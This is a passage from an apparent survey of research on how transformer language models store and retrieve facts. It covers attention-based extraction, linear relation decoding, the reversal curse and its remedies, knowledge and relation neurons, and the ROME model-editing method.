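To find out where extraction happens, Geva and colleagues converted each layer's output at the last position into token scores. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the name. It fell by up to half when they gave the attention layers an early version of the name's vectors, so extraction depends on the enrichment that comes before it.

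Some of the facts appear to be stored in the attention heads themselves. The weights of a single head linked a token of the entity's name directly to the answer in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple". Another linked the first name "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". A model can therefore give a person's correct nationality based on their first name, without having stored that fact about them.

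Later work suggests that the roles of MLP and attention layers vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-based models, but reports that in Qwen-based models the facts are concentrated more in attention. Yona and colleagues, however, found their clearest entity cells in the early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B. One possible explanation is that MLP neurons in Qwen identify the entity while attention supplies many of its attributes.

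#### When the relation comes first

To check whether word order changed their results, Geva and colleagues separated prompts that began with the name from those in which it came later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". Information from the name reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking attention to the relation's words hurt the prediction more, and across a wider range of layers, when the relation came first.

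They attribute that difference to a peculiarity of GPT-like models, in which blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms the prediction whatever the token is. This also inflates the main result. When they left the first token unblocked, blocking the rest of the name reduced the answer's probability by up to 40% instead of 60%.

These tests blocked only the paths into the last position, so they don't show whether "owner" changes what the MLP layers retrieve at "Music" in "The owner of Beats Music is". Its effect on the lookup is probably limited. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes the lookup as depending largely on the subject's name rather than on the preceding context. It cites Geva and colleagues and *Fact Finding* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer factual recall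 at the level of single neurons.

### A formula for each relation

If the facts are available at the name, a simple operation might be enough to read one of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a formula with one matrix W and one vector b for each relation:

object ≈ W · subject + b

The subject is the entity representation at a middle layer. The object is the final layer's output vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. With the right W and b for "plays the instrument", the formula should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that produces "trumpet", and the vector for Carol Jantsch into one that produces "tuba". It would replace all the non-linear processing that normally happens between these two vectors.

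Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from eight examples of a relation, without training it to give correct answers. For each example, they worked out how the object vector would change if each number in the subject vector changed slightly. W is the average of these results, and b is the average of what remains after subtracting W · subject from the real object vector. Because this W underestimated how much the output changes, they multiplied it by a constant, which was the same for every relation in a given model.

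For example, suppose the vector for France is (1, 0) and the vector for Japan is (0, 1). W has one row for each of four words: (2, 0) for Paris, (0, 2) for Tokyo, (2, 0) for euro and (0, 2) for yen. Multiplying each number in the Paris row by the matching number in the France vector and adding the results gives France's score for Paris, 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.

| | Paris | Tokyo | euro | yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
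| W · France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b for "capital" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Capital of France** | **5** | **3** | **2** | **0** |
| b for "currency" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Currency of France** | **2** | **0** | **5** | **3** |

The same entity vector gives Paris for one relation and the euro for the other. Replacing it with Japan's vector gives (3, 5, 0, 2) for "capital", so Tokyo scores highest. The two relations share one W here to keep the example small, but the real method calculates a separate W for each.

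#### How often the formula works

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. The 47 also included word forms, stereotypes and common knowledge such as the colour of bananas, so 48% is not exactly the share for relations between entities. The method worked much less well on the name's input vector, before enrichment.

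Linear methods failed almost completely on some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The model evidently recalls these facts by a different process, or by one too complicated for a single matrix to approximate.

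A formula could predict the model's answers without matching how the model computes them, so Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula and used it to edit the model's representations. They calculated what change to the vector for Miles Davis should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change while GPT-J was running, and checked its answer. For almost all relations, these edits produced the intended answer more often than the formula predicted the model's original answers. For selected relations, they worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's. They measured only the targeted relation, so the results don't show whether the model's answer about Miles Davis's birthplace also changed.

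The formula can also find facts that a model doesn't output. One test prompt contained the sentence "The capital of England is Oslo" twice and then began it a third time. Across 11,891 prompts of this type, GPT-J's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the formula for the relation to the last mention of the subject, the correct answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. The misleading text had changed the answer without removing the fact from the entity representation.

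One complication is that Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from examples that each came after seven others of the same relation. The model could use attention to identify the relation before it reached the name, so the vector at the name might already have been weighted towards the relevant fact.

#### What the entity vector already contains

Rohweder and colleagues avoided this problem with a method that uses no information about the relation. They put an entity into the phrase "X is known for" and calculated which tokens its vector would make more probable at the end. They call this readout an entity lens. For example, they could check how high "Paris" ranked for France without mentioning capitals. They then asked whether these ranks predicted how well the linear formula works for each relation.

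They reproduced the formula's uneven performance in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. The formula agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this agreement and the entity lens's results was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both ranked the relations in the same order. In six other models, including Qwen3.8 27B, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.69, depending on the model and the version of the lens.

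This suggests a relation is easy to read when its answers are already prominent in the entity's vector. Countries are known partly for their capitals, while few people are known for their father's name. The attribute rate was a poor guide by comparison. Its correlation with the formula's success was negative in six models and almost exactly zero in the seventh, which is another reason not to treat a high rate as a list of stored facts.

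How well the formula reads a fact depends on the number of possible answers as well as on the fact's prominence. The formula reads gender from first names quite well, even though names aren't known for their gender, because it has only two answers to choose from. It does even worse than the lens predicts on fathers, mothers and chief executives, because nearly every subject has a different answer.

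The lens was also much less successful with individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between its ranking of an answer and the formula's ranking was 0.24. This is partly because a name doesn't always lead to the intended entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a law firm that shares his surname and is known for work on whistleblowing. Scoring by first tokens was also a problem, because the model's answer to which university a person attended began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the test counted a match on that word as a success.

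### Selecting a fact or adding up clues

The three-step account resembles a database query, in which the relation selects one field from the entity's entry. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023. They measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the score of each possible answer, and how much of that effect came from the entity's name and how much from the words that express the relation.

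Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads, which they call subject heads, read attributes from the name whatever the question is. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still substantially raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads respond mainly to the question, so "has the capital city" leads them to raise the scores of many cities, largely regardless of the country. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, average performance didn't fall, so these heads apparently carry nothing specific to the subject. MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, but not the correct one in particular.

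The correct answer scores highest because both the entity and the relation support it. In the invented example, France's vector supports Paris and the euro equally, and the b for "capital" supports Paris and Tokyo equally, so only their sum singles out Paris. As a side effect, many wrong answers also get high scores, some because they fit the entity and others because they fit the relation.

Mixed heads don't fit this division. They attend to both the name and the relation, and they favour the correct answer over others of its type, partly because information about the subject has already spread to the words after it. Chughtai and colleagues also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They used a small set of handwritten prompts and only briefly checked other models, so it is unclear how much of the recall in current models works by addition.

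Rohweder and colleagues provide some newer evidence for the additive view. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B could correctly name both. The linear formula for "capital" gave the right answer for only 12 of them. They then kept the b for "capital" but took W · subject from the formula for "largest city", and this still gave the capital for 12 countries. b alone produced no correct capitals. A similar swap between the formulas for athletes' sports and playing positions hardly affected the results.

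So b seems to specify the relation, while the entity contributes much the same information to both questions. But the relation's own W makes some difference, because in the opposite exchange, for largest cities, the number of correct answers fell from 12 to 8. Capitals and largest cities are also closely related, as are sports and positions, so the experiment doesn't show that a country's capital and currency could share a W, as they do in the invented example.

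### Estimating what a model knows from a name

If enrichment puts facts at the name, we should be able to predict from the model's representation of the name alone how well it will answer questions about the entity. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a simple probe called KEEN to make this prediction. They gave each model the text "This document describes", followed by an entity such as Napoleon, and took the vector at the last token of the name from about three quarters of the way through the network. The prompt contains no question, so the vector can't reflect one.

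The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It is trained to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities left out of its training data.

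In six models from 2019 to 2023, with up to 13 billion parameters, the best probes' scores correlated with the real accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of the entity's Wikipedia page predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. Separate probes predicted the accuracy of biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

The vector at the name clearly contains information about how much the model knows. The probe could work even if the vector didn't contain the facts themselves, because a general signal of familiarity, like the "known" and "unknown" directions in Gemma 2, could raise or lower its estimate. The probe may also use the type of entity. Gottesman and Geva trained a version on token scores instead of the raw vectors, and found that tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the estimate. The models did better than average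 on samples of politicians, sports teams and films with high scores for these tokens.

The result is also less detailed than a database entry. KEEN might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence that specific information is present. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16, and that entity's KEEN score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed.

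To explain the mismatch, they selected 85 of these other entities, for which average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. They took the vectors at the entity's name from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them just before its end, skipping the layers in between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The entity representations therefore still held the information needed for the answers, but the later layers no longer used it properly. However, the test used ordinary questions such as "In what city was George Washington born?", so the copied vectors could already have contained information from part of the question.

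## How training attaches facts to a name, and in which direction

A model trained to predict the next token can memorise a text word for word without attaching the facts about a person to that person's name, and it then answers questions about them less well. To find out what makes a model attach facts to a name, researchers have to control everything it reads about an entity, which is only practical with invented entities.

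### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer, and the employer's city. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, drawing each sentence from its own set of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In the basic version, each person has one biography, the name appears only in the first sentence, and the attributes always come in the same order.

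Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included the second half's biographies but no questions about them.

The model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly and learned the answers about the first half. For the held-out people, it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on 1,350 passes through the data, also failed. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

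| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The second row shows that shuffled text is no help by itself. The model has to see the same person's facts in several arrangements.

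### Why varied wording moves facts onto the name

To see where the model kept the attributes, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on its last layer at six points in a biography, one just before each attribute. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the employer probe was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the word immediately before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any had appeared, when the model had read little more than the name. In a further test, the model read only the name, and the probes' accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions about held-out people.

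The explanation is that by the time the model has to predict Anya's employer in the fixed order, it has already read her name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, so fewer than 1% of the people share both with anybody else. The model can learn that the person born on that day in Princeton works at Meta, and it will nearly always be right. A question that contains only her name doesn't give the model those other details. The birth date is an exception because it comes straight after the name, and it was the only attribute the model could often give for held-out people (33%).

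When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, with only the name before it, so the name is the only cue that works in every version. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped. With five wordings in the fixed order, it raised the employer probe's accuracy at the first point from 5.5% to 98.1%. The other cues were still available in that experiment, so training seems to make the model rely on whichever cue is easiest to use.

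Some attributes stay attached to other attributes rather than to the person's name. When the training text always gave the employer before the employer's city, the model predicted the city much better once it had read the employer. A well-designed database would similarly store the headquarters once, under the company, but a question about which city Anya works in then needs an extra step to find the employer.

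A model that uses context from both directions doesn't avoid the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model to fill in blanked-out words, and it did well only on birth dates and fields of study. If the blank is "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the most useful cue is the state beside it, so training does little to link the city to the person's name.

Few people have five biographies, but a model may not need that many for everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, where a Llama model wrote the biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't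 have this effect.

The model had apparently learned a general way of storing biographies from those of the celebrities, and it used this method for people who had only one biography each, repeated many times during training. The benefit shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in format, as they often would on the web. The experiment therefore shows how a real model could learn about obscure people without varied text about them, but not how often this happens.

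### The reversal curse

If a fact is available at a name, a question that contains the name can reach it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested what happens when the question starts from the other end. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, and the smaller Llama-7b, on statements about invented people. For some people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". There were 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

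| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name first, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak association in the reverse direction. The training data also included a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way, but it did not generalise this to the people it had seen in only one order.

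Berglund and colleagues then tested for the same effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

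This comparison is less conclusive than the first experiment. The pairs came from GPT-4's own answers about parents, so they favour that direction. GPT-4's training might also have led it to avoid some questions about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. And a model may represent a person poorly if few texts mention them.

#### What the memory uses as its key

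A key-value memory would fail in the same way. In the toy layer at the start of the report, neuron 1 has a key for France and capitals, and its value is Paris. A prompt that begins with Paris and asks for the country doesn't match that key, and the neuron couldn't write "France" even if it did. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens during training. When the model learns "A is B", the update may add information about B to the representation of A, because this helps to predict B. The update need not add information about A to the representation of B, because that wouldn't improve the prediction.

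However, the key is whichever part comes first in the text, and the results for Uriah Hawthorne show that this needn't be the person or the subject of a database triple. The model learned to go from his description to his name, but not the reverse.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested separately whether models can infer an inverse relation and whether they can recall a fact with the names in reverse order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. For the test families, a model might read that A is the father of B, but never that B is the son of A. In the best settings, the models answered "Who is the son of A?", which needs the inverse relation but still goes from A to B, with over 95% accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially when a question went from B to A, even though the models had learned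 how "father" and "son" are related. Diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, didn't have this difficulty.

Models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement in one order and asked about it in the other, and nearly all the models scored 100%. Attention can access both names when both are in the prompt. The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has to recall from its weights.

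Wikidata avoids this problem with an index that also covers objects. A search by object may return a list, since many people are usually born in the same place, so swapping subject and object doesn't always produce a fair question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original fact supports it. But even for one-to-one facts, a language model doesn't automatically get an index like Wikidata's.

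### Training a way back

The simplest remedy is to state each fact in both orders. Popular facts already appear both ways on the web, but Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on the whole internet wouldn't be enough. By Zipf's law, a few things account for most mentions and the rest are rare, so many facts will appear in only one order. They instead trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. These models did much better on reversal tasks and, with the same amount of data, also did better than standard models on ordinary tasks.

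Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated why training on text with blanks helps models answer reversed questions. They trained BERT to fill in the blanks, and trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on a copy of each text with blanks, followed by the full text. On facts about invented celebrities that the models had seen in only one order, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%, while models given standard training answered almost none. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out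 the name that the reversed question would ask for, which showed that the models needed practice in predicting that name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The two vectors were far apart, and in the left-to-right models, a linear probe given the difference between two facts' vectors couldn't tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. They conclude that the model stores the fact and its reverse as separate entries. This evidence is suggestive, but they took the vectors from just before the model answered. The two answers are different names, so the vectors might differ even if both answers drew on one stored fact.

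#### Learning the reverse from "Alice is Alice"

According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the remedies for the reversal curse all expose the model to both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences don't mention Alice's husband, yet a model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

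They explain the effect with a proof for a one-layer transformer. For a simplified version with a single couple, the table shows how strongly the name in the question is linked to each possible answer.

| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Question about Alice** | 1, from "Alice is Alice" | 1, from "Alice's husband is Bob" |
| **Question about Bob** | not in the training data | 1, from "Bob is Bob" |

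Many values for the empty cell would fit the data, but training in this type of model tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, with 0 in the empty cell, and exactly 2 with 1. Training therefore favours 1, which links Bob to Alice. Bob's row then holds 1 for both names, and the relation in the question, which also adds to the scores, decides between them. Without the identity sentences, the cells for "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob" are 0. The norm is then 1 with 0 in the empty cell, and 2 with 1, so the link from Bob to Alice never forms.

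The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so this model has the inverse relation built in. Real models have to learn it, and the billion-parameter model still failed on at least half of the questions. Even so, the experiment shows that a left-to-right model can learn to answer some reversed questions without seeing any of those facts in reverse.

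### Reversed questions in newer models

The reversal problem has shrunk but hasn't disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. By this standard, the strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

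A fact counted as known only if the model answered each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the original text and two reversed it. When they could not reason first, the strongest models failed this test on 25% to 33% of facts. That figure includes failures in both directions, but reversed questions were harder. One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis but not the band when asked about the club.

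In multiple-choice tests, though, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has the fact but can't retrieve it. But a memory that only works forwards would produce the same result. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can recall the Boardwalk from the band's name and match it to the question, without any stored link from the club to the band.

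The same may be true of reasoning, which recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions. A model that reasons before it answers can list several bands and check each one.

### What a model learns first

Real training data, unlike invented biographies, doesn't give every relation a similar amount of text. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through training, using 40 early snapshots and the finished model. They tested 160 facts from ten relations, always with the subject first. They call seven of the relations location-based, though these include official languages and athletes' sports as well as capitals and company headquarters. The answers for the other three are the names of book authors, film directors and company chief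 executives.

OLMo-7B first reached 80% accuracy on location-based relations after about 104 billion tokens, or 4% of its training, and on relations whose answers are people's names after about 293 billion. By then the right name had usually been among its ten most probable answers for a while, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first. Hakimi and colleagues think people's names take longer because the training data contains far more prominent people than prominent places. People's names were also among the answers that the linear formula in the previous section recovered least accurately.

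They then traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to each prediction. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Some were general heads that contributed throughout the sentence, while fact-specific heads contributed only to the answer for a particular fact. From one snapshot to the next, 95% of the general heads kept their role, compared with 48% of the fact-specific ones. Few of the fact-specific heads in the last of the early snapshots had the same role in the finished model, but that snapshot was taken less than a third of the way through training.

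The MLP layers were more stable, and most kept a general role throughout training. This would make sense if they held the facts while attention changed how the model retrieved them, but the method can't establish that. Hakimi and colleagues gave each whole layer a single role, and a layer with thousands of neurons will almost always contribute something to every word. The neurons that respond to a particular entity could therefore change completely during training while their layer was still classified as general.

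## Evidence that facts are also organised by relation or one by one

If a model reads an entity's facts from one vector, damaging the neurons that produce it should affect all of those facts. Suppressing entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B had roughly this effect, although Yona and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of relations. But a model could also store facts in other ways, and in each case switching off a small group of neurons should impair its recall of a different set of facts.

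| How the model stores facts | Neurons switched off | What the model should lose | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By entity | Those for France | France's capital, currency and language | Japan's capital |
| By relation | Those for "capital" | Every country's capital | France's currency |
| One by one | Those for the capital of France | That fact | All other facts |
| Diffusely | Any small group | A little accuracy on many unrelated facts | Most facts |

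Researchers find candidate neurons by comparing prompts, so their choice of prompts influences which neurons they find. A search tends to find neurons that respond to Barack Obama if many of the prompts are about him, or neurons that respond to capitals if many are about capitals. Finding such neurons is therefore weak evidence of how the model organises facts. Stronger evidence comes from disabling the neurons and checking which facts the model loses and which it keeps.

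### Neurons for a single fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express one particular fact, which they called knowledge neurons. They used a 12-layer version of BERT and 27,738 facts, each with about nine wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". A neuron's score for a prompt adds up its effect on the probability P of the right answer as its activation rises from zero to its normal value w:

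score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

If the probability of "Dublin" is normally 60%, but 50% with the neuron set to zero, the neuron scores 0.1. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings, to exclude those that respond only to a particular phrase. This left about four neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

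Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. But the neurons were not entirely specific to single facts, since two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Dai and colleagues also erased the values of the 20 neurons most common among birthplace facts. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by about 1% on other relations. So although the neurons were found by searching for single facts, they behave as if BERT stores facts by relation.

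These experiments don't distinguish storage by fact from storage by entity, because they don't show what happened to Ireland's other facts when the neurons for its capital were switched off. The search also covered only the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and most of the neurons were in the top layers. By those layers, the model may already have combined the entity with the relation. A neuron there could help produce the word "Dublin" even if the fact itself came from the name "Ireland".

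#### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same top layers as the knowledge neurons. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made words such as "several" and "both" less likely, as one would expect if the neuron represented grammatical number. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. They conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

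The effects were also too small to control the output. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most about 5% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the 29% fall in probability, because an answer can lose almost a third of its probability and still rank first.

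Niu and colleagues also tested Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues based on causal tracing. ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the vector at the subject's name triggers a new value. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model's output was to see a lawyer for a toothache, but still a dentist for tooth pain.

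The Canada result is weak evidence against storage by entity, because the reversal curse predicts it. The toothache result is harder to reconcile with a single entry for each thing. The edit apparently attached the new answer to one wording, much as Llama-2 7B gave different answers for different names of the same organisation.

### Neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched directly for relation neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B. For each of 12 relations with more than 300 facts, they set aside 50 facts for testing. From the remaining facts, they compared prompts the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", with four times as many prompts about other relations.

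They then ranked neurons by how well their average activation over a prompt separated the two groups, and treated the top 3,000 as specific to the relation. These make up about 0.4% of the 7B model's 835,584 MLP neurons, a count that also treats each number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron.

For a given relation, no subject appeared in both the search prompts and the test prompts, so neurons for particular subjects can't explain a drop in test accuracy. Setting the 3,000 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the test facts for most relations, while doing the same to 3,000 random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence against storage purely by entity or purely by fact, since in either case facts about new subjects should have survived.

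Using different subjects in the search and test prompts doesn't completely isolate the relation, because both sets used the same templates and types of subject, and answers such as "guitar" could occur in both. The wording is a less likely explanation, since switching off neurons found with English prompts usually also lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Liu and colleagues also searched for neurons specific to types of subject, such as companies. Most of these were different from the relation neurons, but the neurons for companies overlapped noticeably with those for chief executives.

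#### How much each relation depends on its neurons

Accuracy almost never fell to zero, and the effect varied widely between relations. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons switched off. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

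Many facts depended on how many of the group's neurons remained rather than on any particular neuron. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 test questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but failed on them with the top 3,000 off. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of the 103. This resembles storage spread across many neurons within each relation.

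Facts that survived the loss of all 3,000 neurons tended to be more common in Dolma, a large open text collection used in place of Llama-2's unpublished training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

#### Interference between relations

Switching off one relation's neurons sometimes reduced accuracy on other relations. In both models, switching off the neurons for a person's sport also greatly reduced accuracy on their playing position, but switching off the position neurons did not do the same to sport. Switching off the neurons for fathers reduced accuracy on mothers, but this result is less informative because the two relations had many subjects in common and shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in the 7B model.

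In other cases, accuracy rose. The 7B model got better at naming people's mothers when Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons for any one of five other relations. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country improved the 7B model's accuracy on the landmark's continent but reduced the 13B model's, although both had learned from the same data. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because there were only 50 test facts per relation.

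### Editing a fact from either side

*Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it makes a large difference whether an edit changes a triple's object through the entity or through the relation. It should make no difference, because a triple has only one object. The table shows how often ROME edits succeeded in tests of each side.

| Model | Side edited | Success on the entity side | Success on the relation side |
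|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. Edits through the entity mostly carried over to the relation side, but edits through the relation mostly failed on the entity side. This asymmetry would fit a model that attaches facts to names. However, Wei and colleagues explain little about how the test prompts for the two sides differed, so one set might have been harder.

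They also repeated causal tracing with noise on the words for the relation instead of the name. Across 1,207 statements, the important locations moved to higher MLP layers and to middle and upper attention layers. They take this as evidence that attention stores part of the relational knowledge. But this noise mainly damages information about the relation, so the test shows where the model uses that information, which needn't be where it stores the fact.

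### Where tracing finds a fact and where edits work

If changing the weights of layer 6 changes a model's answer, it is tempting to infer that layer 6 held the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers: the causal tracing effect of the MLP outputs around that layer, and how well ROME worked there. They measured ROME's success by the probability p of the new answer:

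rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible increase.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Causal tracing placed many facts well outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME normally edits. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

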